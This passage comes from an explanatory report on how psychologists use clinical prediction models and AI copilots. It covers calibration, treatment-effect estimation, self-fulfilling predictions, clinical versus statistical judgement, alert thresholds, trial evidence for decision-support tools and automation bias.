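A threshold of 2% is useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcome occurs. Among clients to whom the model gives a 4% risk, about 4 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to rank people correctly by risk, which researchers usually report as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to a random person who won't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

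A model can rank clients well but be badly calibrated. If a programming error doubled every estimate, the clients would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change. But a client with a true risk of 1.5% would appear to have a risk of 3% and would receive a call she didn't need. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

They also want models to give a probability instead of sorting people into "high" and "low" risk. OxSATS gives the probability of suicide in the 12 months after self-harm, based on 11 routinely recorded facts. It had an AUC of 0.77 and good calibration when its developers tested it on new data. A probability is particularly helpful near a cut-off. The flagged clients in the worked example have an average risk of 3.9%, but some just above the cut-off might have a risk of 1%, too low to justify even a phone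 call, and the psychologist can't identify them if the screen shows only "high risk".

A model that is well calibrated in one clinic may not be in another, where the clients, treatments or base rate differ. Developers therefore need to test a model on people outside the group it learned from, but they often don't. According to *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, two earlier reviews of psychiatric models found that only 20% and about 30% of studies included such a test. A service that buys a copilot can roughly check its calibration for a common outcome, such as dropout, by comparing a few hundred estimates with what happened. Most services would have too few suicide attempts to learn much from the same check.

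### The client at most risk may not be the one who benefits most

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score can point a psychologist to the wrong client. Imagine that a clinic has one place in a more intensive treatment and two clients who could take it. These are invented figures for their chance of recovery:

| | Current treatment | Intensive treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
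| Client B | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

Client A has the worse prognosis (the forecast of how a client will do on their current treatment), so a dashboard that ranks clients by risk would put her first. But the intensive treatment would hardly change her chances, and it would help client B considerably. Giving the places to 100 clients like B would produce 15 more recoveries, compared with two more for 100 clients like A.

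The gain is the treatment effect. A clinic might still choose client A because it thinks the worst-off clients should come first, or because she has already waited a year. A psychologist can defend these value judgements. But it would be a mistake to choose her because the software showed a red triangle next to her name and the clinic believed red meant "most likely to benefit".

A trial in cancer care shows that an accurate early warning may not help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, describes how doctors started chemotherapy sooner after an early rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, but their patients did not live longer. An off-track alert in therapy could fail in the same way if it correctly identifies clients who are getting worse but the psychologist has nothing better to offer them.

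Treatment effects are much harder to learn than prognosis because each client receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how the same client would have done on another. Comparing clients who changed treatment with those who didn't can give the wrong answer. Suppose that changing treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 30% for people with severe depression and from 60% to 70% for people with mild depression. Suppose also that psychologists change treatment more often for severe cases, for 80 of 100 severe clients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Then 38% of the clients who changed treatment recover, compared with 52% of those who didn't, so changing treatment looks harmful even though it helps both groups.

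The clinic's records will then contain 100 clients who changed treatment, of whom 24 + 14 = 38 recovered. Among the 100 who didn't, 4 + 48 = 52 recovered. A program that compared the two groups would make changing treatment look harmful, even though it helps everyone.

A statistician who knows how severe each case was can correct for this. But psychologists also change treatment for reasons they never record in a usable form, such as a strained silence, a client who has stopped doing his homework, or a feeling that therapy is making no progress. If those reasons also predict recovery, adjusting for PHQ-9 scores won't remove the problem. Allocating treatment at random will, but finding out which clients benefit most takes far more participants than finding out whether a treatment works on average.

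When a copilot shows a different success rate for each treatment, the psychologist should ask where the rates came from. If they came from ordinary records, the differences may mostly reflect which clients tended to receive each treatment.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model of survival and reserves the treatment for the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model appears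 to work better than before.

A therapy service short of places could make the same mistake. In this invented case, it has 100 clients with long-standing depression and 100 with recent depression. It has always treated everyone, and 30% of the first group and 60% of the second recover. Without therapy, 10% and 50% would recover. The service adopts a model that correctly learns the 30% and 60% recovery rates from past records, and offers therapy only to clients with the better forecast.

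The recovery rate among clients with long-standing depression falls to 10%, while the rate in the other group stays at 60%. The service has lost 20 recoveries. It would have lost only ten by turning away the clients with recent depression instead. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates clients who recover from those who don't, rises from 0.65 to 0.77. A manager who watched only this figure would think the new policy was a success. If the developer retrained the model on the new records, it would predict a 10% chance of recovery for clients with long-standing depression, and the case for turning them away would look even stronger.

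A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted that 30% would recover and only 10% did. But calibration can also worsen because a copilot helped. Suppose it correctly estimates that 30 of 100 clients will drop out. Their psychologists phone them and deal with the problems, and only 15 drop out. The estimate is now too high because the clients got help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the situation they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it can't have improved their decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people to whom it made no difference.

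The paper's proof covers a simplified case in which the earlier policy treated everyone or no one and patients fall into just two groups. Real clinics are more complicated, and the paper doesn't show how often such harm occurs, although its simulations produced it under quite ordinary assumptions. It does show that an accurate forecast is not enough to justify a policy. A service also has to track who gets treatment and how they do, preferably by giving the software to some clinicians at random and comparing their clients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' clients.

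A psychologist can contribute to the same effect without any formal policy. If she sees "unlikely to respond" on a screen, she might set less ambitious goals, offer fewer sessions or give up sooner. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* warns of this danger in intensive care for brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. Nearly 70% of the patients its model classified as at high risk of death survived to leave hospital, and the paper says that nobody should use the classification to limit treatment. When a client is predicted to respond poorly to therapy, looking for a better treatment is safer than expecting less of the client.

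### Whether the psychologist predicts better

A long line of research suggests that a psychologist's corrections could make the software's predictions worse, even though this report has so far described the psychologist as the person who corrects the software.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed rule combines the information, for example by adding points for each risk factor. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that Meehl reviewed twenty studies forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

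Later reviews mostly supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that rules were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies and concluded that the rule was "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the human judge.

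A rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, and it doesn't give extra weight to a vivid story or a recent client's death. On average, however, rules do only modestly better than clinical judgment, and in many studies the two did about equally well. Even then, a rule may be worth using because it is quicker.

This evidence is a serious objection to the idea that a human should always have the last word. Overrides improve accuracy only if the psychologist is right more often than the model *when they disagree*. Suppose they disagree about whether 100 clients will drop out, and the model is right about 60 of them. If she overrides it every time, someone is answerable for the predictions, but 20 more of them are wrong than if she had accepted the model's.

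The findings apply to tested statistical rules, so they give the psychologist no reason to defer to a language model that reads a client's notes and writes "high risk of dropout". The old studies also don't show that any particular copilot beats the psychologist who uses it.

Meehl himself allowed for exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula predicts, with good reason, that a man will go to the cinema that evening, but he broke his leg in the morning. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is too rare for the formula to include and its effect on his plans is obvious.

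Good reasons to change a model's estimate are harder to find in therapy than psychologists may think. If a model gives a client a 30% chance of leaving therapy early, and she says that she is moving to another country next week, the psychologist should raise that estimate to nearly 100%. The impression that she seems really committed is a much weaker reason to lower the estimate, because most of the clients who dropped out in the past probably seemed committed to someone, and the model's 30% already takes them into account.

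The death of the teacher's father lies somewhere in between. It explains why her scores got worse in week six, and the dashboard has no record of it. But it doesn't show that she will recover without a change in treatment. To treat the bereavement as a broken leg, the psychologist would need reason to think that clients who deteriorate after a death recover more often than others with the same scores. The psychologist may well be right, but she should repeat the questionnaire in a week or two to find out.

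The harm from a mistaken override also depends on whether the override adds care or removes it. The electrician from the assessment example scored 0 on the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts but later said that he went to bed hoping he wouldn't wake up. If a model used only the questionnaire, his psychologist has information that the model lacked. Asking him more questions and arranging a call would do little harm even if she was wrong. If the model recommended a call and she cancelled it because he seemed cheerful that day, a mistake could do far more harm.

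Clinics could find out whether overrides help by recording each one with its reason and checking later what happened, as *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends. A pattern might reveal something missing from the model, or show that staff override it too readily. This works for dropout, which is common, but hardly works for suicide attempts. If psychologists dismissed 100 of the flags in the earlier example at random, about four of those clients would be expected to attempt suicide. A psychologist who dismissed ten would probably see no attempts even if she chose the flags at random, and might wrongly credit her own judgement.

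*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a different division of labour that several scholars have proposed, in which people choose the relevant facts and a model combines them. A psychologist working this way would ask about suicidal thoughts, notice that a client has slowed down and enter what she finds, and a tested rule would then weight those facts. She would have more say over what goes into the prediction and less over the final number. This may be a better use of her skills than adjusting a percentage by instinct, if the software lets her enter what she notices.

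Meehl's comparison concerns predictions, which can turn out to be right or wrong, so it doesn't show that the rule should also choose the action. If the psychologist writes, "I think her risk of dropout is 10%, not 30%", she is disputing the forecast, and the evidence gives her reason to be cautious. If she writes, "Her risk is 30%, but she doesn't want a second session each week", she accepts the forecast and is reporting what the client wants. When a copilot records both as "recommendation overridden", a clinic that tries to reduce its override rate could discourage psychologists from listening to their clients.

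### Choices made before the psychologist sees the screen

The psychologist makes only part of the decision, because other people have already chosen what the software predicts, when it raises an alarm and which options it displays.

A developer who wants to predict "dropout" must first define it in terms a computer can apply, such as missing two appointments and not returning within 60 days. This definition does not distinguish a client who left because she felt better from one who left because she felt humiliated, so the software may prompt the psychologist to keep both in therapy. A model of "recovery" based on the PHQ-9 may favour treatments that relieve symptoms quickly over ones that help a client leave a violent partner. A suicide model trained on hospital records can count only attempts that brought someone to hospital.

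Managers often choose the threshold, the score above which a visit counts as "high-risk". In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, researchers who work with American health systems report that the systems' leaders set it by considering the model's accuracy, the intervention's effectiveness and how many people the service can handle. The cut-offs under consideration were the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of scores.

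A percentile cut-off is convenient for planning but does not reflect absolute risk. A service with 10,000 clients that flags the top 5% will flag 500 people, even if a local factory closes and everyone's risk doubles. Spittal and colleagues mention a study in which the top 5% accounted for 43% of suicide attempts over the next 90 days; the other 57% occurred among people below the cut-off.

Sometimes a statistical formula sets the cut-off. *Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation*, which concerns students at university counselling services, uses a reference threshold of about 13% based on the Youden index, which finds the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. A cut-off chosen this way still implies a judgement about how much worse a missed student is than a false alarm, even though nobody has to state it. By the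 formula earlier in this section, a threshold of 13% suits an action whose benefit is about seven times its harm. That may be far too high for a friendly conversation and too low for calling a student's parents against her wishes. The researchers found that the model had positive net benefit at that threshold, which shows that using it beat treating all students or none on those implied values, but not that the values are right for a particular action.

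The display may have the greatest influence because it is easy to overlook. If the copilot lists three treatments that the clinic provides, the psychologist may not think of a fourth offered elsewhere, such as couple therapy. Waiting two weeks and measuring again is often sensible, but it rarely appears as a treatment. Psychologists can always add their own option, but a busy one may choose from the list, partly because of the over-reliance discussed later in this report.

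Human judgement contains the same hidden choices. Every psychologist has some level of risk at which she intervenes, and she has probably never written it down. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that some clinicians intervene readily because they fear missing a suicide, while others try harder to avoid unnecessary intervention. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes building a system as an opportunity, because it obliges people to state values that usually go unspoken. Colleagues, clients and a court can examine and criticise a written threshold of 2%.

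At a minimum, a copilot should show the psychologist the exact outcome it predicts, the period the prediction covers, the probability for this client, the alert threshold and who set it. It should also let her apply a different threshold when a client's circumstances or wishes call for one, and add options to those it lists. Without these features, she can accept or reject an alert but can't tell what judgement she is accepting.

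Even with a well-designed screen, staffing limits what an override can achieve. If the service has staff for 500 calls and the software has filled all 500 places, a psychologist worried about the client ranked 501st can override the score, but she will have to make the call herself or persuade a manager to move someone else down the list.

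## Using predictions to choose and adjust treatment

A clinician can use a prediction to choose a treatment, to notice that it isn't working, or to respond when a client may be in danger. Researchers have run randomised trials of software for each purpose. Almost all of this software uses statistical models built from past clients' records, not language models, so the results apply only partly to newer copilots.

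### Choosing between therapies

A program that compares two therapies for one client needs to estimate the client's outcome under each. One method is to train one model on past clients who had CBT and a second on past clients who had counselling, and then enter the new client's details into both. Suppose the models predict that the teacher's PHQ-9 score will be 8 at the end of CBT or 10 at the end of counselling. The 2-point difference is her predicted advantage from CBT. For another client the two predictions might be almost identical, and the choice could then depend on waiting times or his preference.

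The easiest way to test such a model is on old records, by comparing clients who happened to get the therapy it would have recommended with clients who happened to get a different one. In *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*, Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues (2023) summarise four such tests in which their own group took part. The table gives, in standard deviations, the advantage of receiving the recommended therapy. One standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is about 6 points in patients starting therapy, so an advantage of 0.5 would be about 3 points.

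| Therapies compared | Patients in the test | Advantage, all patients | Advantage, strongest recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR (a trauma therapy using eye movements) or trauma-focused CBT | The same 317 used to build the model | 0.40 | Not given |
| Three forms of exposure therapy for trauma | The same 149 used to build the model | 0.47 | Not given |
| CBT or psychodynamic therapy | 413 held back from the model | 0.09 | 0.33 |
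| CBT or person-centred therapy for depression | 255 from a separate source | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The models did well on the patients they were trained on, but this is an easy test because a model also picks up accidental patterns in its training data. On new patients, the overall advantage was small and in both cases could have been due to chance. The advantage was clearer among patients for whom the model predicted a large difference between the two therapies. A copilot should therefore show the size of the predicted difference and make no recommendation when it is close to zero. Most of these comparisons also involved patients who were not randomly assigned to a therapy, so they have the problems described in the previous section.

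### Stratified care in England

A stronger test comes from four services in what is now NHS Talking Therapies. These services normally use stepped care. Most patients start with a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help with up to eight half-hour sessions, and those who are still unwell can move on to up to 20 hour-long sessions of psychotherapy. In stratified care, software predicts at the first assessment who is likely to do badly and recommends that they start psychotherapy straight away.

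In *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 clinicians to one approach or the other. The clinicians assessed 951 patients by telephone and entered the same types of information for each, including depression and anxiety scores, daily functioning, personality traits, employment and ethnicity. In the stratified group, a computer program estimated each patient's chance of full remission and classified patients with a poor outlook as complex cases. It recommended high-intensity therapy for them and for patients with conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, for which national guidelines already recommend it. The clinician discussed the recommendation with the patient and recorded the final choice of treatment, which a different clinician then provided.

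Among patients who began with clinically significant depression, 52.3% in the stratified group reached remission, compared with 45.1% in the stepped group. Remission meant finishing with a PHQ-9 score below 10 and at least 6 points lower than at the start. The software led to about seven more remissions per 100 patients, at an extra cost of about £105 per patient treated. Anxiety did not improve significantly more in the stratified group, and about 31% of patients dropped out in each group.

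It is less clear that prediction produced the benefit, because the program also gave far more patients high-intensity treatment (57%, compared with 29% under stepped care). Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this increase, rather than matching patients to treatments, may explain the result. A service might do as well by giving more people psychotherapy without an algorithm.

They had also expected complex cases to gain the most, but the results don't support this. Remission among complex cases was 39.4% with stratified care and 33.8% with stepped care, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the other patients, remission was 58.3% with stratified care and 48.3% with stepped care. The stepped group had only 65 complex cases, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit for them. But the program is based on the assumption that patients with a poor prognosis will gain more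 from intensive therapy, and this trial doesn't clearly support that assumption.

In the stratified group, 286 patients went straight to high-intensity therapy but only 160 were complex cases, so at least 126 simpler cases went too, because of the guideline rules or because a clinician chose it. This suggests how the simpler cases may have benefited. Stepped care has similar rules, so the software may have helped partly by applying them more consistently, and a printed checklist could do some of that.

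The trial has other weaknesses. Clinicians knew their group before they recruited patients, and the stratified group had more patients (583 against 368), more of whom were complex cases or unemployed. That imbalance would be more likely to hide a benefit than create one. The researchers also measured each patient's outcome at the last session attended, which on average came later in the stratified group. Although the program uses ethnicity to make its prediction, 95% of the patients were white, so the trial can't show whether it directs people from ethnic minorities to the right treatment.

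Clinicians in the stratified group followed the program's recommendation for 90% of patients. In the stepped group, choices matched what the program would have recommended for 63%, only a little better than chance. The program clearly changed what clinicians did, but the paper doesn't report whether those in the stratified group were right to reject its recommendation in the other 10% of cases. The stratified group also assessed more patients in the same working hours, apparently because clinicians using stepped care sometimes had to consult a supervisor before deciding. This saved time, but it means that the program replaced some conversations with an experienced colleague.

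### When therapists didn't follow the recommendation

The Trier Treatment Navigator, developed at a university clinic in Germany, makes a more detailed recommendation. All clients receive CBT, and the program suggests whether the therapist should spend the first ten sessions mainly on solving problems, mainly on building motivation, or on a mixture of the two. It searches the clinic's records for the past clients who most resemble the new one and calculates how much they improved under each strategy.

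Suppose the program finds 60 similar clients, 20 for each strategy. Those whose therapists focused on problem-solving improved by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for motivation and 0.7 for a mixture of the two, so the program would recommend problem-solving. But with only 20 clients in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.3, so the therapist would need to see these numbers as well as the recommendation.

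In *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (2021), Schwartz, Deisenhofer and colleagues randomly gave 335 of 538 therapist-client pairs access to the Navigator and left the other 203 without it. Clients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy did about 0.3 standard deviations better than clients whose therapists did not.

This figure doesn't isolate the effect of overriding the software, because the researchers randomised access to the system but each therapist decided whether to follow its advice. A therapist may give up on problem-solving because the client keeps missing sessions or has just lost his job, and such a client might do worse under any strategy. The therapists who followed the advice may also have differed from those who didn't. These differences could explain some or all of the figure, though following the advice could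 also have helped.

The Navigator also sends therapists feedback on clients' progress throughout treatment. For this feedback, Schwartz and colleagues could compare the randomised groups, and they found no overall effect. The same therapists treated clients in both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the system to clients who were meant to go without it. Outcomes were better when therapists viewed the feedback positively and had confidence in it. Those attitudes may have improved outcomes, but therapists may also come to like feedback that shows their clients improving. In their 2023 review, Lutz and colleagues write that following the recommendation "resulted in" the gain of 0.3, but they don't mention that the feedback had no overall effect.

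### Two trials of antidepressant choice

Trials in prescribing face the same difficulty. Aifred, a Canadian system for depression, uses a deep-learning model to estimate the patient's chance of remission on particular treatments. *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* explains that the system also has fixed rules, taken from Canadian guidelines, that use the patient's scores at each visit to show whether she is responding. The doctor can choose any treatment at any time.

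Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested a system that gives doctors an AI's probabilities together with guideline rules. They randomised groups of patients with moderate or severe depression. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which group the patients were in, a precaution missing from most studies in this field. Patients in both groups could fill in questionnaires online, so the questionnaires alone can't explain a difference between the groups. However, because doctors received the probabilities and the rules together, the trial can't separate their effects. It was also small, with 94 patients listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Depression*, which names the company Aifred Health first. The journal's profile of *Sonia Israel*, a co-author who works for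 that company, describes the study as "preliminary evidence" that using the system over time can improve outcomes, which seems about right for a trial of this size.

PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from Oxford, was tested on far more people. According to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, it uses data from drug trials and health records to predict how each antidepressant would suit the patient, lets her indicate which side effects matter most to her, and produces a ranked list for her to discuss with her doctor. Because the ranking includes what the patient values, it is closer to a full decision in the sense of the previous section.

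Researchers in Brazil, Canada and the UK randomly assigned 540 adults with depression to PETRUSHKA or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the prescribed drug, compared with 27% of the usual-care group. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 in the PETRUSHKA group and 9.2 in the usual-care group, a difference of about 2 points after adjustment. The 24-week result is much less certain than the eight-week one because it includes only 129 people from each group, fewer than half of those who started. Everyone also knew which group they were in. Patients who help to choose their drug may keep taking it for that reason, even if the algorithm ranks drugs no better than their doctors would. The researchers warn that the missing data and the lack of blinding limit the results.

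The University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls this the first time anyone has shown a clinical prediction tool in mental health to be effective. The English trial of stratified care, published more than four years earlier, arguably did so first.

A recent trial with a different method was less encouraging. *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder* describes algorithms that use biological and behavioural markers to predict who will respond to each drug. Patients whose drug matched their markers did no better than patients whose drug didn't. People with favourable markers for both drugs responded more often (71.4%) than those with favourable markers for neither (42.9%), which the paper presents as a 66.8% boost in the response rate. But these were different kinds of patient,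 so the comparison doesn't show whether using the markers to choose a drug helps. The markers seem to have identified people who were likely to improve, but not which drug to give them.

### Noticing that treatment isn't working

Once therapy has begun, the psychologist has to decide whether to continue with the plan. According to *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy*, a pilot study from Argentina, about 30% of clients don't improve and 10% reliably get worse. The study also reports that the average clinician is poor at recognising when treatment is failing and tends to overestimate their own results. One likely reason is that therapists hear an explanation for every bad week, and each explanation seems sufficient by itself.

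Progress feedback gives her something to compare those weeks with. *Why do patients go off track?* describes how the Trier Navigator does this. The program selects past clients who resemble the current one and who improved, and fits a curve to their scores. The curve uses the logarithm of the session number, so it falls quickly at first and then levels off, as clients' symptoms often do. It then sets a failure boundary for the client's own scores and recalculates it at every session from the sixth to the thirtieth.

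The Navigator uses a different symptom questionnaire, but the same method would work with the teacher's PHQ-9. Suppose that similar clients who improved had also started at about 16, and that their scores followed this curve on average:

expected score = 16 − 3 × ln(session number)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0 for session 1 and about 1.79 for session 6. Suppose also that at any given session, nine in ten of those clients were no more than 4.5 points above the curve, and that the clinic uses this margin as its boundary.

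| Session | Expected score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | Too early to use |
| 6 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

In session 6 the teacher scores 17, and the software shows an alert because clients like her who recovered were down to about 11 by then. A score of 14 would also have been worse than expected, though within the boundary. A psychologist looking at the raw scores might think that little had changed, because 17 is only one point worse than when she started.

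The alert depends heavily on the comparison group. If clients like her had improved half as fast, the expected score in session 6 would be 13.3 and the boundary 17.8, so a score of 17 would not set off the alert. The psychologist should therefore know which clients the curve is based on. The psychologist should also expect some false alarms, because one in ten of the clients who eventually improved would have been over this boundary at any given session, and more than one in ten would have been over it at some point in treatment.

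The death of the teacher's father in week five may still be a good reason to keep the treatment plan unchanged. But the teacher had also stopped taking sertraline, which her psychologist learned only in session seven. If the alert in week six had prompted the psychologist to ask what else had changed, including medication, she might have found out a week earlier. An alert can be useful even if the plan is right, as long as it prompts the psychologist to ask a question she would have skipped because she already had an obvious explanation.

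### What progress feedback achieves

Lutz and colleagues count over 40 trials of progress feedback, far more than have tested treatment selection. In the two most recent large meta-analyses they cite, clients whose therapists received feedback did better than those in usual care by 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations, or a little under one point on the PHQ-9. For clients at risk of treatment failure, the advantage was 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations, or up to about 1.7 points. Feedback also reduced dropout slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.19, which would lower a 30% dropout rate to about 26%.

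These are small effects on top of a treatment that already works, and feedback is cheap. In a randomised trial with 2,233 patients in the English talking therapy services, also led by Delgadillo, feedback raised the share of patients who reliably improved by about 8%, according to Lutz and colleagues. It cost an extra £15.17 per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. If the 8% means eight more patients in every hundred, the service paid roughly £190 for each additional improvement. Stratified care had an even chance of being worth the money if a service was willing to pay £1,320 per additional improvement. The two trials are not directly comparable, but a clinic with a limited budget would have good reason to start with the questionnaires.

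The quality of the research is uneven. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol, points out that many studies were too small to detect effects of this size, and that some used the same questionnaire for the feedback and for judging the outcome. A therapist who sees PHQ-9 scores every week may focus on whatever the PHQ-9 asks about, and her client, knowing she will read the answers, may want to please her. Either could make the scores overstate how much the client's life has improved.

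*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, which reviews ten meta-analyses, found the best evidence for common mental health problems and weaker evidence for very severe disorders. The effects for off-track clients were larger when the system also gave therapists clinical support tools, which help them decide what to do next. In the Trier system, clients answer further questions every five sessions about suicidality, motivation, their relationship with the therapist, support from other people and control of their emotions. If there seems to be a problem in one of these areas, a second warning appears, which the therapist can click to open worksheets, instructions and videos. In some of the videos, actors play clients in difficult moments so that the therapist can practise replying.

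That may also explain why some therapists don't benefit from feedback. If a psychologist has neither the time to find out why a score is too high nor an alternative to offer, the alert only adds to her responsibility.

### Alerts about suicide risk

An alert about suicide risk first has to get the clinician's attention. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of displaying the same prediction at neurology clinics in Tennessee. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, though some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk. When each patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. The trial included the 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) where the estimated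 risk was at least 2%.

In 289 of these visits, chosen at random, a window popped up on the clinician's screen and stayed until she dealt with it. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record, and the clinician had to move her cursor over them to see more. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the panel notice.

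The paper describes this as an 18-fold higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times higher, which is still a large difference between two displays of the same information. This matters for any copilot that shows risk as a coloured icon on a dashboard, because a clinic could display an accurate model's output correctly and see almost no change in what its staff do.

Clinicians also may not always follow through on a decision to assess someone. In the medical records, Walsh and colleagues found a documented assessment for only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits where the clinician had chosen to assess the patient. Those 63 visits were 22% of all visits with the pop-up, compared with 4% for the passive notice and 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. Some clinicians may have assessed patients without recording it.

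The trial tested whether clinicians would ask patients about suicide. It does not show that the alerts prevented any suicide attempts. For an alert to do that, the patient must also answer honestly, and someone must offer help that works. Walsh and colleagues state that the trial was too small to detect a change in suicidal behaviour, and the records show no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the following 30 days.

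The absence of attempts is also surprising because the 561 patients had an average predicted risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within the month. The assessments can't explain the difference, because most patients in both groups never had one. Some attempts may be missing from these records because the patients were treated elsewhere, but more likely the model greatly overestimated risk in neurology patients. It may still have ranked them usefully, but its percentages would have badly misled anyone who used them to set a threshold.

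Psychologists already ask most new clients about suicide, so an alert at intake would add less than it did in neurology. It might add more in the twelfth session, when nobody has raised the subject for two months. In the neurology clinics, pop-ups would have interrupted about one visit in 12. Many more therapy clients would probably exceed a 2% threshold, and a psychologist who sees the same pop-up four times a day will soon close it without reading it.

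A larger trial is planned among mental health patients in three American health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a gap in the systems' usual procedure. Staff rely on the last question of the PHQ-9, and a full risk assessment is expected only if the patient reports thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days or nearly every day. If the patient denies such thoughts or skips the question, the process may stop there. A model might alert a clinician to a patient like the electrician in the earlier example, who answered 0 but has a past overdose in his record.

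### What carries over to language models

No published randomised trial yet appears to have tested a language model that advises psychotherapists on choosing or changing treatment. The nearest evidence comes from primary care in Kenya, where a clinic company added a language model called AI Consult to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study whose contact authors include OpenAI staff, suggests that such tools can reduce clinicians' errors. It also reports that the reduction depended on fitting the tool into normal visits and actively encouraging clinicians to use it.

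A later randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, with more than 9,600 patients, measured patient outcomes. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, clinicians with AI Consult wrote better diagnostic notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians used the same records system without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. Even a perfect tool could have prevented failure in only about two patients in a hundred. Psychotherapy leaves more room for improvement because so many clients don't recover, but the Kenyan trial is a reason not to assume that better treatment plans will lead to better outcomes.

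The findings about clinicians should carry over fairly well to language models, because they concern how people use software more than the type of model. Clinicians overlook passive notices, their attitude to a system affects how they use it, and they need something practical to do after an alert. A language model could help with this last need by finding the right worksheet or guideline passage more quickly than a clinician could through a menu.

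The measured benefits do not carry over to recommendations from a language model. A model that reads the teacher's file and writes "a motivation-focused approach is recommended" has not compared her with 1,234 past clients at a clinic in Trier, so the trial there is no evidence of whether the advice is good. The psychologist also can't check how often clients with that recommendation got better, unless someone has recorded the model's recommendations and followed up with the clients.

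A sensible copilot would therefore use a tested statistical program for the expected curve and the alert, and a language model to gather material that might explain an alert. But if asked why the teacher is off track in week six, the model would search her notes, find the mention of her father's death, and write a sympathetic and plausible paragraph about grief. It could not mention the sertraline, because nobody has written that down yet. A psychologist who accepted the paragraph would have less reason to ask the teacher what else had changed.

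## Checking the copilot's output without deferring to it

The teacher's psychologist could read that paragraph about grief carefully, agree with all of it and sign it without comparing it with anything or thinking about the case beforehand. Her signature would prove only that she approved the text.

### Why careful readers miss errors

Reading a fluent draft shifts the reader's own judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose a psychologist would have put a client's risk of dropping out at 20%, but she reads the copilot's estimate of 40% first and settles on 30%. She may feel that she has reached a moderate view of her own, although she has moved halfway to the copilot's figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a shift of roughly this size, whereas advice usually moves people about 30% of the way. The shift was larger under time pressure and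 occurred whether or not the AI was accurate.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls errors of commission and omission. A psychologist makes an error of commission if she leaves the copilot's "Denies suicidal ideation" in a note after hearing the client say it would be easier not to wake up. She makes an error of omission if she never asks about medication because nothing on the screen prompted her to. Rereading the draft may help her catch the false sentence, but it doesn't help her notice the question she never asked.

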